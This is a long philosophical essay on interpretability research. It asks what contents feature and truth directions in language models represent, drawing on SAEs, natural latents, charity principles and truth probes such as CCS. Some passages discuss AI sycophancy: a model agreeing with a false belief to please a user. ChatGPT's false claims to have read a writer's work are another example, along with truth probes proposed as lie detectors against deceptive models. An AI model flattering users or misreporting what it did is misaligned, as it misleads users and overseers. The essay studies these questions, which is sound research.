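Random weights may produce readable features because text is already sparse. Any particular word is absent from most passages, and a random network may scramble this structure without destroying it. An SAE can then recover features that correspond to individual words and are easy to label.

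So a label that people find natural doesn't show that the feature is natural for the model, because the feature's readability can come entirely from the text. This doesn't mean that SAE features of trained models are artefacts, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. The features of a random network carry information about the input, but the network does nothing useful with it, so they fail Harding's condition of use. A measure of naturalness for the model should give different results before and after training, and human readability often doesn't. Entropy distinguishes trained from random networks better, but a feature can respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract, as the noise control's high entropy shows.

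### Agreement between models

A category found in several different networks is more likely to be natural in the world than one found in a single network. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then compared each picture's nearest neighbours with its caption's. If a picture of a dog and its caption share two of their ten nearest neighbours, the overlap is 0.2. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest average overlap was only about 0.16.

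Later results are mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator to convert the list of numbers one model computes for a whole text into the list another model would compute, without showing it both lists for any text. The translated lists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real ones. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, the models were still similar in which items were neighbours, but most of the apparent similarity in overall geometry disappeared.

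Even strong agreement between two networks might not reflect the world. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and other texts, and chose what to record, so networks trained on this material could converge on human habits of description. Adding satellite images and medical scans would help less than it might seem, since people designed the instruments and decided where to point them. But the world constrains what people write and photograph, so human data are also evidence about it. A researcher who wants to label a language model's directions may also not mind if the shared categories are human ones.

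A more important objection for feature directions is that matching overall geometry can't single out any direction as natural. Suppose the distances between all texts were the same in two networks. We could then rotate one activation space onto the other, and every direction in the first would have a counterpart in the second, including the directions for *grue* and for any other gerrymandered category that the first network's activations separate. To single out natural directions, we would need to know that the same directions are privileged in both networks.

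### Natural latents

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell try to say what kind of category different minds would have to share, starting from how children learn words. Suppose a child's view of a scene consists of a million bits, and a word could stand for any yes-or-no property of the view. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such properties. From each example, the child learns at most whether the word applies to one view, so picking out the right property would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. Children often need only a few, so most of these properties can't be candidates for the word's meaning. This is an argument for something like Lewis's constraint, but it doesn't rely on physics.

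Wentworth and Lorell's proposed candidates are natural latents. A latent is a variable that one infers rather than observes, and it is natural, relative to a way of dividing the data into parts, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, the parts tell us nothing more about one another.
- **Redundancy.** We can still work out the latent if we ignore any one part.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and we toss it in ten batches of 100. The coin's bias meets both conditions, because the batches are independent once we know the bias, and any nine of them reveal it. The result of the first toss fails redundancy, because we can't recover it without the first batch. If two observers make the same predictions about new data, a theorem guarantees that their natural latents match, so each observer can work out the other's.

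The conditions can hold approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell tested this on a standard dataset of four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers. They ran the same clustering algorithm twice from different starting points. Each run's cluster label had an entropy of about 1.57 bits. Their theorem limits the uncertainty left in one label once we know the other, and the limits here were 0.37 and 0.44 bits, if we ignore small differences in the two runs' predictions. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits, so the runs had found nearly the same clusters.

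This is a small demonstration. Mediation held automatically, because the algorithm assumes that the measurements are independent within a cluster, and the two "observers" were copies of one program looking at the same four measurements. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to handle approximate agreement about predictions, and they say that cluster labels are far too simple for most words. The choice of parts also matters, and here they assume that different minds would agree about what is near what in space and time. This assumption is weaker than a list of fundamental properties, but it plays the same role as Lewis's choice of language.

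For a language model, we might treat the words of a text as the parts. *In French* would then be a good candidate for a natural latent, since we can ignore any word and still recognise the language. *Harmful* would be a poor one on short requests, since if we ignore the word "bomb" in "How do I make a bomb?", we can no longer tell whether the request is harmful. So a direction for harmfulness could be perfectly linear and still not correspond to a natural latent of the words.

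### Error correction

The remaining proposal is to look at which signals a network preserves and which it suppresses. Feature directions in superposition overlap, which creates small false signals that could build up if every layer passed them on. Theoretical work on superposition predicts that a network computing with more features than dimensions must suppress small signals while preserving real ones, and that this requires treating feature directions differently from other directions. A direction treated this way is natural for the model in a strong sense, because the computation itself distinguishes it.

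Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the prediction in five steps:

1. Run the model on five tokens of web text and take the last token's activation at an early layer.
2. Turn the activation towards a chosen direction by some angle without changing its length, and let the later layers run.
3. Measure how far the activation moves near the end of the model. Small turns have little effect, so the response starts with a plateau. Record how large a turn it takes to cross a threshold.
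4. Repeat this for a second direction and for mixtures of the two.
5. Find the exponent p that best describes the mixtures.

For step 5, let r₁ be the push along the first direction, as a fraction of the push that would cross the threshold along that direction alone, and let r₂ be the same for the second. A mixture crosses the threshold when

r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, an equal mixture crosses the threshold when r₁ and r₂ are both 0.71. The total push is √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1, so mixing makes no difference and neither direction is special. If p is 3, both have to reach 0.79 and the total push is 1.12. The mixture needs a harder push because the network is more sensitive to the two pure directions than to mixtures of them. If p is 2, a network can't be especially sensitive to more directions than it has dimensions, which is too few for superposition.

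Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found these averages in a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters:

| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for concepts such as gender, wealth and French | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| The most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
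| Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for concept directions also held in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2. The comparison with directions from randomly paired texts is the most informative, because those directions are calculated in the same kind of way and lack only a shared concept.

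However, the effect is small. The median p for concept directions was 2.3, so an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true p may be higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tested directions moderately misaligned with those features. But that network differs too much from a language model for the numbers to be comparable. The plateaus may also have another cause, such as a general tendency in the model to pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones.

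These results give some support to the idea that a model learns human categories. People chose the concepts in the first row, and the model favoured the directions for those concepts over mixtures. The controls were random rather than gerrymandered, so the results don't yet test *green* against *grue*. One could run that test with a direction for, say, *French on a weekday or German at a weekend*.

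A high p doesn't show that a direction is a feature, either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and tentatively concluded that some of them don't otherwise behave like features.

We can also score a single direction without mixing it with another. The gain is how much a small increase in activation along the direction before a layer increases the activation along it after the layer. The score is the average gain on texts where the activation is already large, minus the average gain on texts where it is small. If these are 1.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.6, and the layer is strengthening real signals relative to noise. A layer with the same gain at all activation strengths scores 0, but it might still use the direction, so a low score shows only that the layer doesn't strengthen signals along the direction relative to noise.

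### Are directions the right units?

Most of these measures score directions one or two at a time, which makes sense if directions are the units of the model's computation. Critics use the term "strong feature hypothesis" for the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis combined with the claim that people can understand each direction in isolation. If that hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what the model does, and people could check the list for dangerous features.

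A direction might be essential to a model, and the model might correct errors along it, even though nobody could discover its meaning from a list of texts. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. If a direction kept such a count, the count would correspond to nothing in the text, so we would have to understand the procedure before we could tell what the direction meant.

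Some of a model's knowledge may have no corresponding direction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can follow a rule or pursue a goal without containing anything that represents it. For example, a chess program may select a move because it searched through thousands of continuations, even though no part of the program represents the reason for the choice. Similarly, a model could behave deceptively without having a direction for deception.

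A defender of feature directions can accept both points. They show that a catalogue of directions would be incomplete, but the directions in it could still have content. A criterion for the content of some directions doesn't require every computation to use them. The objection still raises a problem for any single score of naturalness. If a direction's content depends on how the rest of the network uses it, and different parts use it differently, it might be a natural unit in one part of the computation but not in another.

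### When the measures disagree

The *Einstein* direction is a good unit by the standard of sparsity, because one active entry replaces three, but not by the standard of canonical units, because it breaks down into more general features. A direction for the single word "coffee" is readable and sparse, but a random network may have one too. In a network without nonlinear steps, a concept can have a linearity of 1 but get no special protection, so p is 2 whenever the concept's effects are at right angles to those of the other direction.

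Such conflicts affect the choice between *harmful* and *of the kind I was trained to refuse*. To compare these contents, we would compute a direction for each, using requests on which they differ, such as harmful ones that the developers overlooked. If Yang and colleagues' formula is a guide to language models, linearity may favour the second content, because refusal training rewards that distinction. Agreement between models would probably favour *harmful*, because developers differ in what they train their models to refuse, while the models learn about harm from much the same texts. Both measurements would be correct, since linearity concerns what is natural for this model and agreement concerns what is natural more widely. We would still have to decide which kind of naturalness a direction's content depends on.

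None of these measures determines which end of a direction means *true* and which means *false*. Swapping the two reverses the concept's direction in every context, which changes neither its linearity nor p. A natural latent also remains natural if we swap the names of its values.

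## What would a charitable reading of the model's outputs settle?

Swapping the labels *true* and *false* in the two-value network changes none of its effects and hardly affects any measure of naturalness, but under the swapped labels the middle layers are wrong about almost every statement. Principles of charity count that much error against an interpretation. Philosophers have proposed several such principles, which don't always favour the same interpretation.

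### Four kinds of charity

Donald Davidson's principle of charity, defended in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), favours interpretations that make a speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought error makes sense only against a background of agreement. If someone seems to deny that the earth is large, solid and beneath our feet, we may doubt that they are talking about the earth.

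Choosing the interpretation that makes the most beliefs true can give the wrong answer. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, retell an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Alex, who thinks he can read character from faces, looks at Bea and decides that she is brave, honest and generous. Bea is none of these things, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, is all three. Alex believes that "she" is brave, honest, generous and in front of him. Three of these four beliefs are true if "she" refers to Ceres, and only one is true if it refers to Bea. Counting true beliefs therefore selects Ceres, although Alex is obviously thinking about Bea.

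In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, which says we should interpret people so that their beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as ours do. This allows for errors we can understand. Anyone who trusted faces might make Alex's mistakes about Bea, but no ordinary process would give Alex beliefs about Ceres.

Under Lewis's similar principle, we should interpret Karl as reasonable in what he believes and does, judging his beliefs by his evidence and training. Applied strictly, this principle differs from Grandy's over mistakes that are common but unreasonable. For example, many gamblers think that red is due after five blacks in a row. Grandy's principle of humanity lets us attribute this belief to them because people do think this way, while a strict demand for rationality counts against doing so.

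Williamson proposes choosing the interpretation that maximises knowledge. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him because he can see her. If "she" referred to Ceres, his three beliefs would be true only by luck, so they would not be knowledge. Under this principle, unlike Lewis's, a false belief based on good but misleading evidence does not count in an interpretation's favour.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Williamson's idea to AI systems, but they maximise the interpreter's knowledge rather than the system's, because we assign contents to these systems in order to learn things. They use the principle to choose between theories of what fixes content, and the chosen theory then assigns the contents. In one of their examples, an invented network called SmartCredit classifies loan applicants. A programmer labels thousands of past cases for its training and mistakenly marks three people, A, B and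 C, as high risk. The network's output "high risk" means *high risk, or one of A, B and C* if its content is whatever the cases with that label have in common, but it means *high risk* if its content is what the programmer intended.

Counting pieces of knowledge doesn't help much here, because the two contents are equivalent for every applicant except A, B and C. If the network outputs "high risk" for A, the longer content makes the output trivially true and *high risk* makes it false, so the count slightly favours the longer content. To prefer *high risk*, we have to consider how much we learn from the output as well as how often it is true.

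Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise another difficulty for theories that make meaning depend on the reader. If the wind blows sand into the shape of a sentence, a reader can understand it as easily as a sentence written by a person, yet the marks in the sand mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald think such theories may be able to explain this difference but haven't yet done so.

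### From a speaker to a direction

None of these principles mentions single directions. Davidson's interpreter doesn't look inside the speaker at all, and Cappelen and Dever mainly discuss a system's outputs. We can still apply charity to a direction if we assume that the words the model writes have their usual meanings and that we already know the contents of its other states. The procedure has four steps:

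1. Give the direction a candidate content.
2. For each prompt, work out what the model would be asserting or relying on if the direction had that content.
3. Count how much of this is true, or how much is reasonable given the information in the prompt.
4. Prefer the candidate with the highest count.

A content like *harmful* isn't a complete statement, so the prompt supplies the rest. If the direction is active on a request, the model is relying on the claim that this request is harmful.

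Suppose a language model has a direction like the variable in the two-value network. The activation is high for some statements, which the model then repeats and builds on, and low for others, which it denies. In a test of 100 factual statements, half of them true, the activation is high for a true statement or low for a false one in 95 cases. The model is right about 95 of the statements if high activation means *true*, and about 5 if it means *false*.

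This count uses the same evidence as the activation criterion, but information alone couldn't have settled the question. Anyone who knows whether a statement is true also knows whether it is false, so the direction carries equal information about both. Charity gives us a reason to prefer the content on which the model is usually right.

### When the prompts ask for fiction

Suppose the researcher asks the same model for stories set in a world with a different geography. In one story Paris is in Spain, so the activation along the direction is high for "Paris is in Spain" and low for "Paris is in France". The activation matches the real world on only 20 of 100 statements from these stories.

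| What a high value means | Right on 100 factual statements | Right on 100 statements from stories |
|---|---|---|
| *true* | 95 | 20 |
| *false* | 5 | 80 |
| *true in the world the text describes* | 95 | 90 |

Enough statements from stories can reverse the ranking of *true* and *false*. If the researcher tests 100 factual statements and n from stories, reading the direction as *true* makes the model right 95 + 0.2n times, and reading it as *false* makes it right 5 + 0.8n times. These are equal when n is 150, so *false* makes the model right more often once stories supply more than 60% of the statements. But surely a direction's meaning can't depend on how many stories a researcher asks for.

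One solution is to leave the stories out of the count. A novelist who writes that Paris is in Spain hasn't made a mistake, because she is only pretending to assert it. Davidson applied his principle to sentences that a speaker holds true, and he thought an interpreter could recognise this attitude before knowing what the sentences meant. We can get evidence of what the novelist holds true by watching where she goes when she wants to visit Paris. We have fewer such clues for a model that only writes text, but more for one that can book train tickets.

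Alternatively, we could adopt the third content, which makes the model right 185 times out of 200. Or we could say that the direction means *true* in both settings, but that the model believes the factual statements and only supposes the fictional ones. The difference would then be in the model's attitude rather than in the direction's content. It is hard to choose between these two interpretations on grounds of charity, because the same outputs are excusable under both.

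Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because both influence what a system does and both are fairly coherent. Philosophers say that someone accepts a claim if they treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not they believe it. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts also depends on the practical stakes. To separate them, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the model in many settings. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with the behaviour of the whole system and use internal methods alongside it.

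### What interpretivists conclude

Charity is central to interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes accurate predictions over a wide range of possible circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground would, because the desire is no simpler and predicts less. Someone's desire for coffee, however, explains a trip to a café far more simply than an account of their cells would.

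Lederman and Mahowald first defend the opposing idea that language models are more like libraries or photocopiers, whose text gets its meaning from the people who wrote the originals. They argue that even new sentences can get their meaning this way. New names are harder for this view to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him in the training data.

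An intention to use the name for Robespierre would explain this and also predict how the model answers further questions about Marion Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They say much more work is needed to establish how reliably models can do such things.

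A charitable reading takes "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre, since most of the model's sentences about Starlight are true of him. But other members of the Committee died with him, and models sometimes get facts wrong. If we had independent evidence that some direction represents Robespierre, we could check whether it was active when the model wrote "Marion Starlight". The result would be better evidence of whom the name refers to than another sentence that is true of him.

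Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in the journal version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models have internal representations but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence for these attitudes, because they divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But users supply the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal.

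Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by using broader notions of belief and desire. In his sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

Even a successful interpretation of this sort wouldn't give any direction a content. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, for an interpretivist, whether a system has particular internal states isn't directly relevant. To give a direction the content *Paris is in France*, we also have to show that the direction plays the role of that belief in producing the model's behaviour, which requires the causal evidence that the behavioural criterion uses.

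### Trained to imitate and to please

Goldstein and Levinstein note an obvious reason to doubt that charity suits language models. Training rewards a model first for predicting text and then for giving replies that people like, so it doesn't directly reward truth. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank replies for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and used the rankings to train the model further. A false reply can rank well if the contractor doesn't notice the error.

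Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. A model continuing a physics textbook, for example, will do better if it represents some physics. This supports charity about the model's internal states, but it doesn't show that any particular output reports them. They also suggest that a model might give different people different answers because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

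Lewis's principle can accommodate this better than Davidson's, because someone who wants to please can reasonably say something false. But allowing for that desire also makes the outputs harder to interpret. Suppose a user is sure that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model agrees. We could interpret the model as believing this and wanting to inform the user, or as disbelieving it and wanting to please him. Both interpretations make the reply reasonable. As with the diner and her soup, we can change the beliefs we attribute without changing the predicted behaviour if we also change the desires.

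We can ask the model again on behalf of a user who is sure of the opposite. If it now denies that the wall is visible, flattery becomes a more likely explanation of its first reply. We can also check the direction that was high for true statements in the earlier example. If it is low for the claim about the wall whichever user is asking, then reading the direction as *true* makes the model right internally both times, and flattery explains the false reply. If it changes with the user's opinion, *what the user thinks* is a better reading. So we should apply charity to what the model relies on internally as well as to what it writes.

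### The network or the character

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic discusses a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any training as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. Anthropic points out that completing the story requires modelling the beliefs and desires of Linda, David and the story's implied author. Suppose a direction is high for "David will support Linda" when she asks him. This is correct if the direction represents what Linda thinks, but wrong if it represents what the author takes to be true in the story. We can't use charity to interpret the direction until we know whose view it is supposed to represent.

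The chat assistant is also a character. *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the original version as thin, since ChatGPT's first instructions began with little more than the statement that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. *The persona selection model* describes a network as having flexible circuitry for simulating authors and other circuitry that determines what kind of author to simulate. If so, the outputs would express the simulated author's beliefs, but the feature directions would belong to the network.

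Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a model might produce a separate agent. An agent that plays chess with a user has the goal of winning and no interest in the poetry another agent wrote the day before. An interpretivist could then explain the behaviour in each session by beliefs and desires, even if the sessions have little in common.

Maximising truth separately for each character the model plays is awkward for directions, because they persist from one session to the next and the same weights produce and use them. If the model plays an astronomer in one session and a believer in a flat earth in another, the value along a direction might be high for "the earth is round" in the first and low in the second. Interpreting each character separately could then give the same direction opposite meanings. It is simpler to give the direction one content, such as *true according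 to the character speaking*, and allow some characters to be wrong. But then a high value wouldn't show that the network itself takes the statement to be true, if it makes sense to say that a network takes anything to be true.

### Errors that charity hides

A principle that favours interpretations with more true beliefs also favours those that count mistakes as successes. Suppose a direction is active on 100 requests, all of which the model refuses. Ninety are harmful, and ten are harmless but contain violent words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The model was wrong ten times if the direction means *harmful*, but never if it means *worded like a harmful request*. Davidson's principle of charity, applied as a simple count of true beliefs, favours the second meaning, so here it makes the disjunction problem worse.

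The other forms of charity do better. The ten mistakes are understandable, since a person reading in a hurry might make some of them, so the principle of humanity doesn't count heavily against *harmful*. On Lewis's principle, we also have to ask whether the refusals were reasonable. Believing that a request is harmful is a good reason to refuse it, but believing that it merely contains violent words isn't unless we also suppose that the model wants to refuse anything worded that way. *Harmful* therefore explains all 100 refusals with fewer odd desires, but it requires us to attribute ten false beliefs to the model. How to weigh false beliefs against odd desires is as unclear as how to weigh naturalness against fit.

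Misplaced charity can also mislead the people who use a model. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a conversation in which ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it could read and assess her work, although it wasn't retrieving her texts. On the plain meaning of "read", we can say what was wrong with these assurances, because ChatGPT didn't do what it said it could. Taking "read" to mean *produce plausible comments about* would make them true and hide the problem. The paper argues that the plain meaning also encourages users to misunderstand how ChatGPT works.

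An interpretivist can agree, because charity applies to everything a speaker says, and ChatGPT uses "read" in its ordinary sense in countless other sentences. If we change the word's meaning to make a few assurances true, we make many of those other sentences false. We could make an exception for the conversation with Guinzburg, but then we would need a more complicated interpretation just to avoid attributing a mistake that is easy to explain. People who comment on an essay have usually read it, and a model trained on their writing could easily learn to say that it has too.

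Researchers could fix the content they assign to a direction and then test it on new prompts, as with the alignment maps. This would rule out exceptions invented to excuse particular errors. It wouldn't rule out the content *worded like a harmful request*, because a researcher might have proposed that from the start and it could also be right about every new request.

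## What does a direction that separates true from false statements represent?

In many language models, researchers have found directions along which true statements score high and false ones score low. They often call these truth directions, and some hope to use them as lie detectors. Suppose one of them scores high on "Paris is in France" and low on "Paris is in Spain". A high value might mean that the statement is true, that people widely believe it, that the speaker in the text would assert it, or that someone rating the model's replies would approve of it. All four interpretations fit both examples, and they fit most statements that a researcher can label with confidence, because those usually concern well-known facts. If a high value means that a rater would approve, a lie detector based on the direction will miss false statements that raters like.

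### Searching for consistency

Most truth probes learn from labelled statements, so nobody can train them on questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

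1. Write out a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record an activation from each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't easily detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the two activations into numbers between 0 and 1, p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No".

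The training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first part of the loss is small when the two numbers add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second part is small only when the smaller number is close to 0. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two values of 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not depend on which answer is correct.

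Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They also tried placing some wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The speaker in such a prompt seems likely to give another wrong answer, so the result counts against the view that the direction represents *this speaker would assert it*. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the models, so this evidence comes from only one model.

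If a probe's two numbers always add up to 1, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which label means *true* and which means *false*. Burns and colleagues therefore reported whichever labelling was more accurate. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle settle the matter. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false, so it should score like B. Under the swapped labels, "and" would have to mean *or*. The same test could be used to choose between *true* and *false* in the two-value network, provided that we already know what "and" means.

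### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the structure is not unique to truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can assign 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both parts of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is true. A second theorem shows that, with a small correction to the loss, one can change any probe's answers to any others without changing its loss.

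These proofs, like Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps, don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used probes to classify each review as positive or negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead predicted perfectly which word was there.

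In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this needn't involve representing an opinion, since a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice. That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her opinion of the new text, yet when the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics.

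These results show what CCS finds, but the model may represent more. Even with Alice's opinion in the prompt, the activations separated positive from negative reviews, though less prominently. Collin Burns had suggested that the truth-like features in a model would be few enough to check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

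### Negation and causal tests

Probes trained with labels can also find the wrong feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained such probes on LLaMA 30b, using Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, although their training data covered only other subjects. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Scores rose only to between 53% and 60% when the training data also included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. CCS did no better than 57%, usually because its probes had learned to detect negation.

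A probe whose output was unrelated to truth would get about 50% of the statements right. This one scored lower because it tended to rate the false statements higher than the true ones. It may have been responding to whether the words in a statement go together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "doesn't" between them.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other contents that would have scored well on the original data, including *true and easily verified online* and *accepted by the scientific community*. They also argue that consistency can't exclude such contents. For any property P of a statement x,

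Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1,

so *true and commonly believed* seems to be as consistent as *true*. However, this equation pairs *true and commonly believed* with its opposite, whereas a direction should have the same content for a statement and for its negation. "Scandium has the atomic number 21" is true, but most people have no opinion about it, and its negation is false. Both should therefore score low on a direction that means *true and commonly believed*, which violates the requirement that the scores add up to 1. So obscure facts can separate the two contents, and the argument works only for facts that most people know.

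*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler and more varied statements, including negated ones. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The wording can't explain this accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of the comparisons alone, and it scored 49% on the Spanish statements. The probability of the text isn't enough to explain the accuracy either. For negated Spanish statements, truth and probability correlated at −0.89, and probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on data of that kind.

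Marks and Tegmark also tested what their directions caused. They gave the model statements about Spanish words to complete with "TRUE" or "FALSE", and added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They measured the effect as

(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

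If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.4 for altered false ones, the effect is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. An effect of 1 means the model treats the altered statements as true with the same confidence as statements that are true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. Directions found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified the same statements about as well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, respectively.

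This is good evidence that the model uses something along the direction, but it doesn't support *true* over other interpretations. If the model represented a statement as widely believed, or as likely to please a rater, it would presumably also complete it with "TRUE". A difference of means between probable and improbable text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though the corresponding probe was poor at recognising truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish *true* from *commonly believed*.

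### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal representation of truth would need in order to play the role of belief. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
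- **Coherence.** It gives consistent verdicts on a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
- **Uniformity.** We can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Accuracy is a form of charity, and Herrmann and Levinstein connect it to Davidson's principle. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis, but reasonableness is harder to test, and they think true beliefs explain a model's success better. Coherence is also charitable, because both Davidson and Lewis thought that we can't attribute any beliefs unless they largely fit together. Use, the behavioural criterion, excludes a case Levinstein and Herrmann described earlier, in which an uncle's stock predictions are always wrong. His nephew makes accurate forecasts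 by reversing them, but the uncle doesn't trade on those forecasts, so they aren't his beliefs.

Uniformity comes closest to naturalness. It counts against a direction whose high end means *true* for cities and *false* for numbers, which is as gerrymandered as the predicate *grue*. Lewis thought naturalness helps to make an interpretation correct, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity because it makes a representation useful to us. They would still say that a model that tracked truth differently in each subject has beliefs in some sense.

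The standards don't distinguish among the four contents on ordinary data. A direction that represents what people widely believe will be accurate on well-known facts, fairly coherent about them and uniform across subjects, and the model may well use it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many properties coincide with truth on any dataset that researchers can label reliably. Use is also hard to test without knowing the model's goals, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but write different things.

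### Do the directions transfer?

Experiments have given mixed results on whether truth directions work uniformly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the layer also matters. Its probes, trained on simple facts, were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked false negated statements above true ones almost without exception. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement. A direction from an early layer may therefore need a different label from one in a middle layer, even if both were trained on the same statements.

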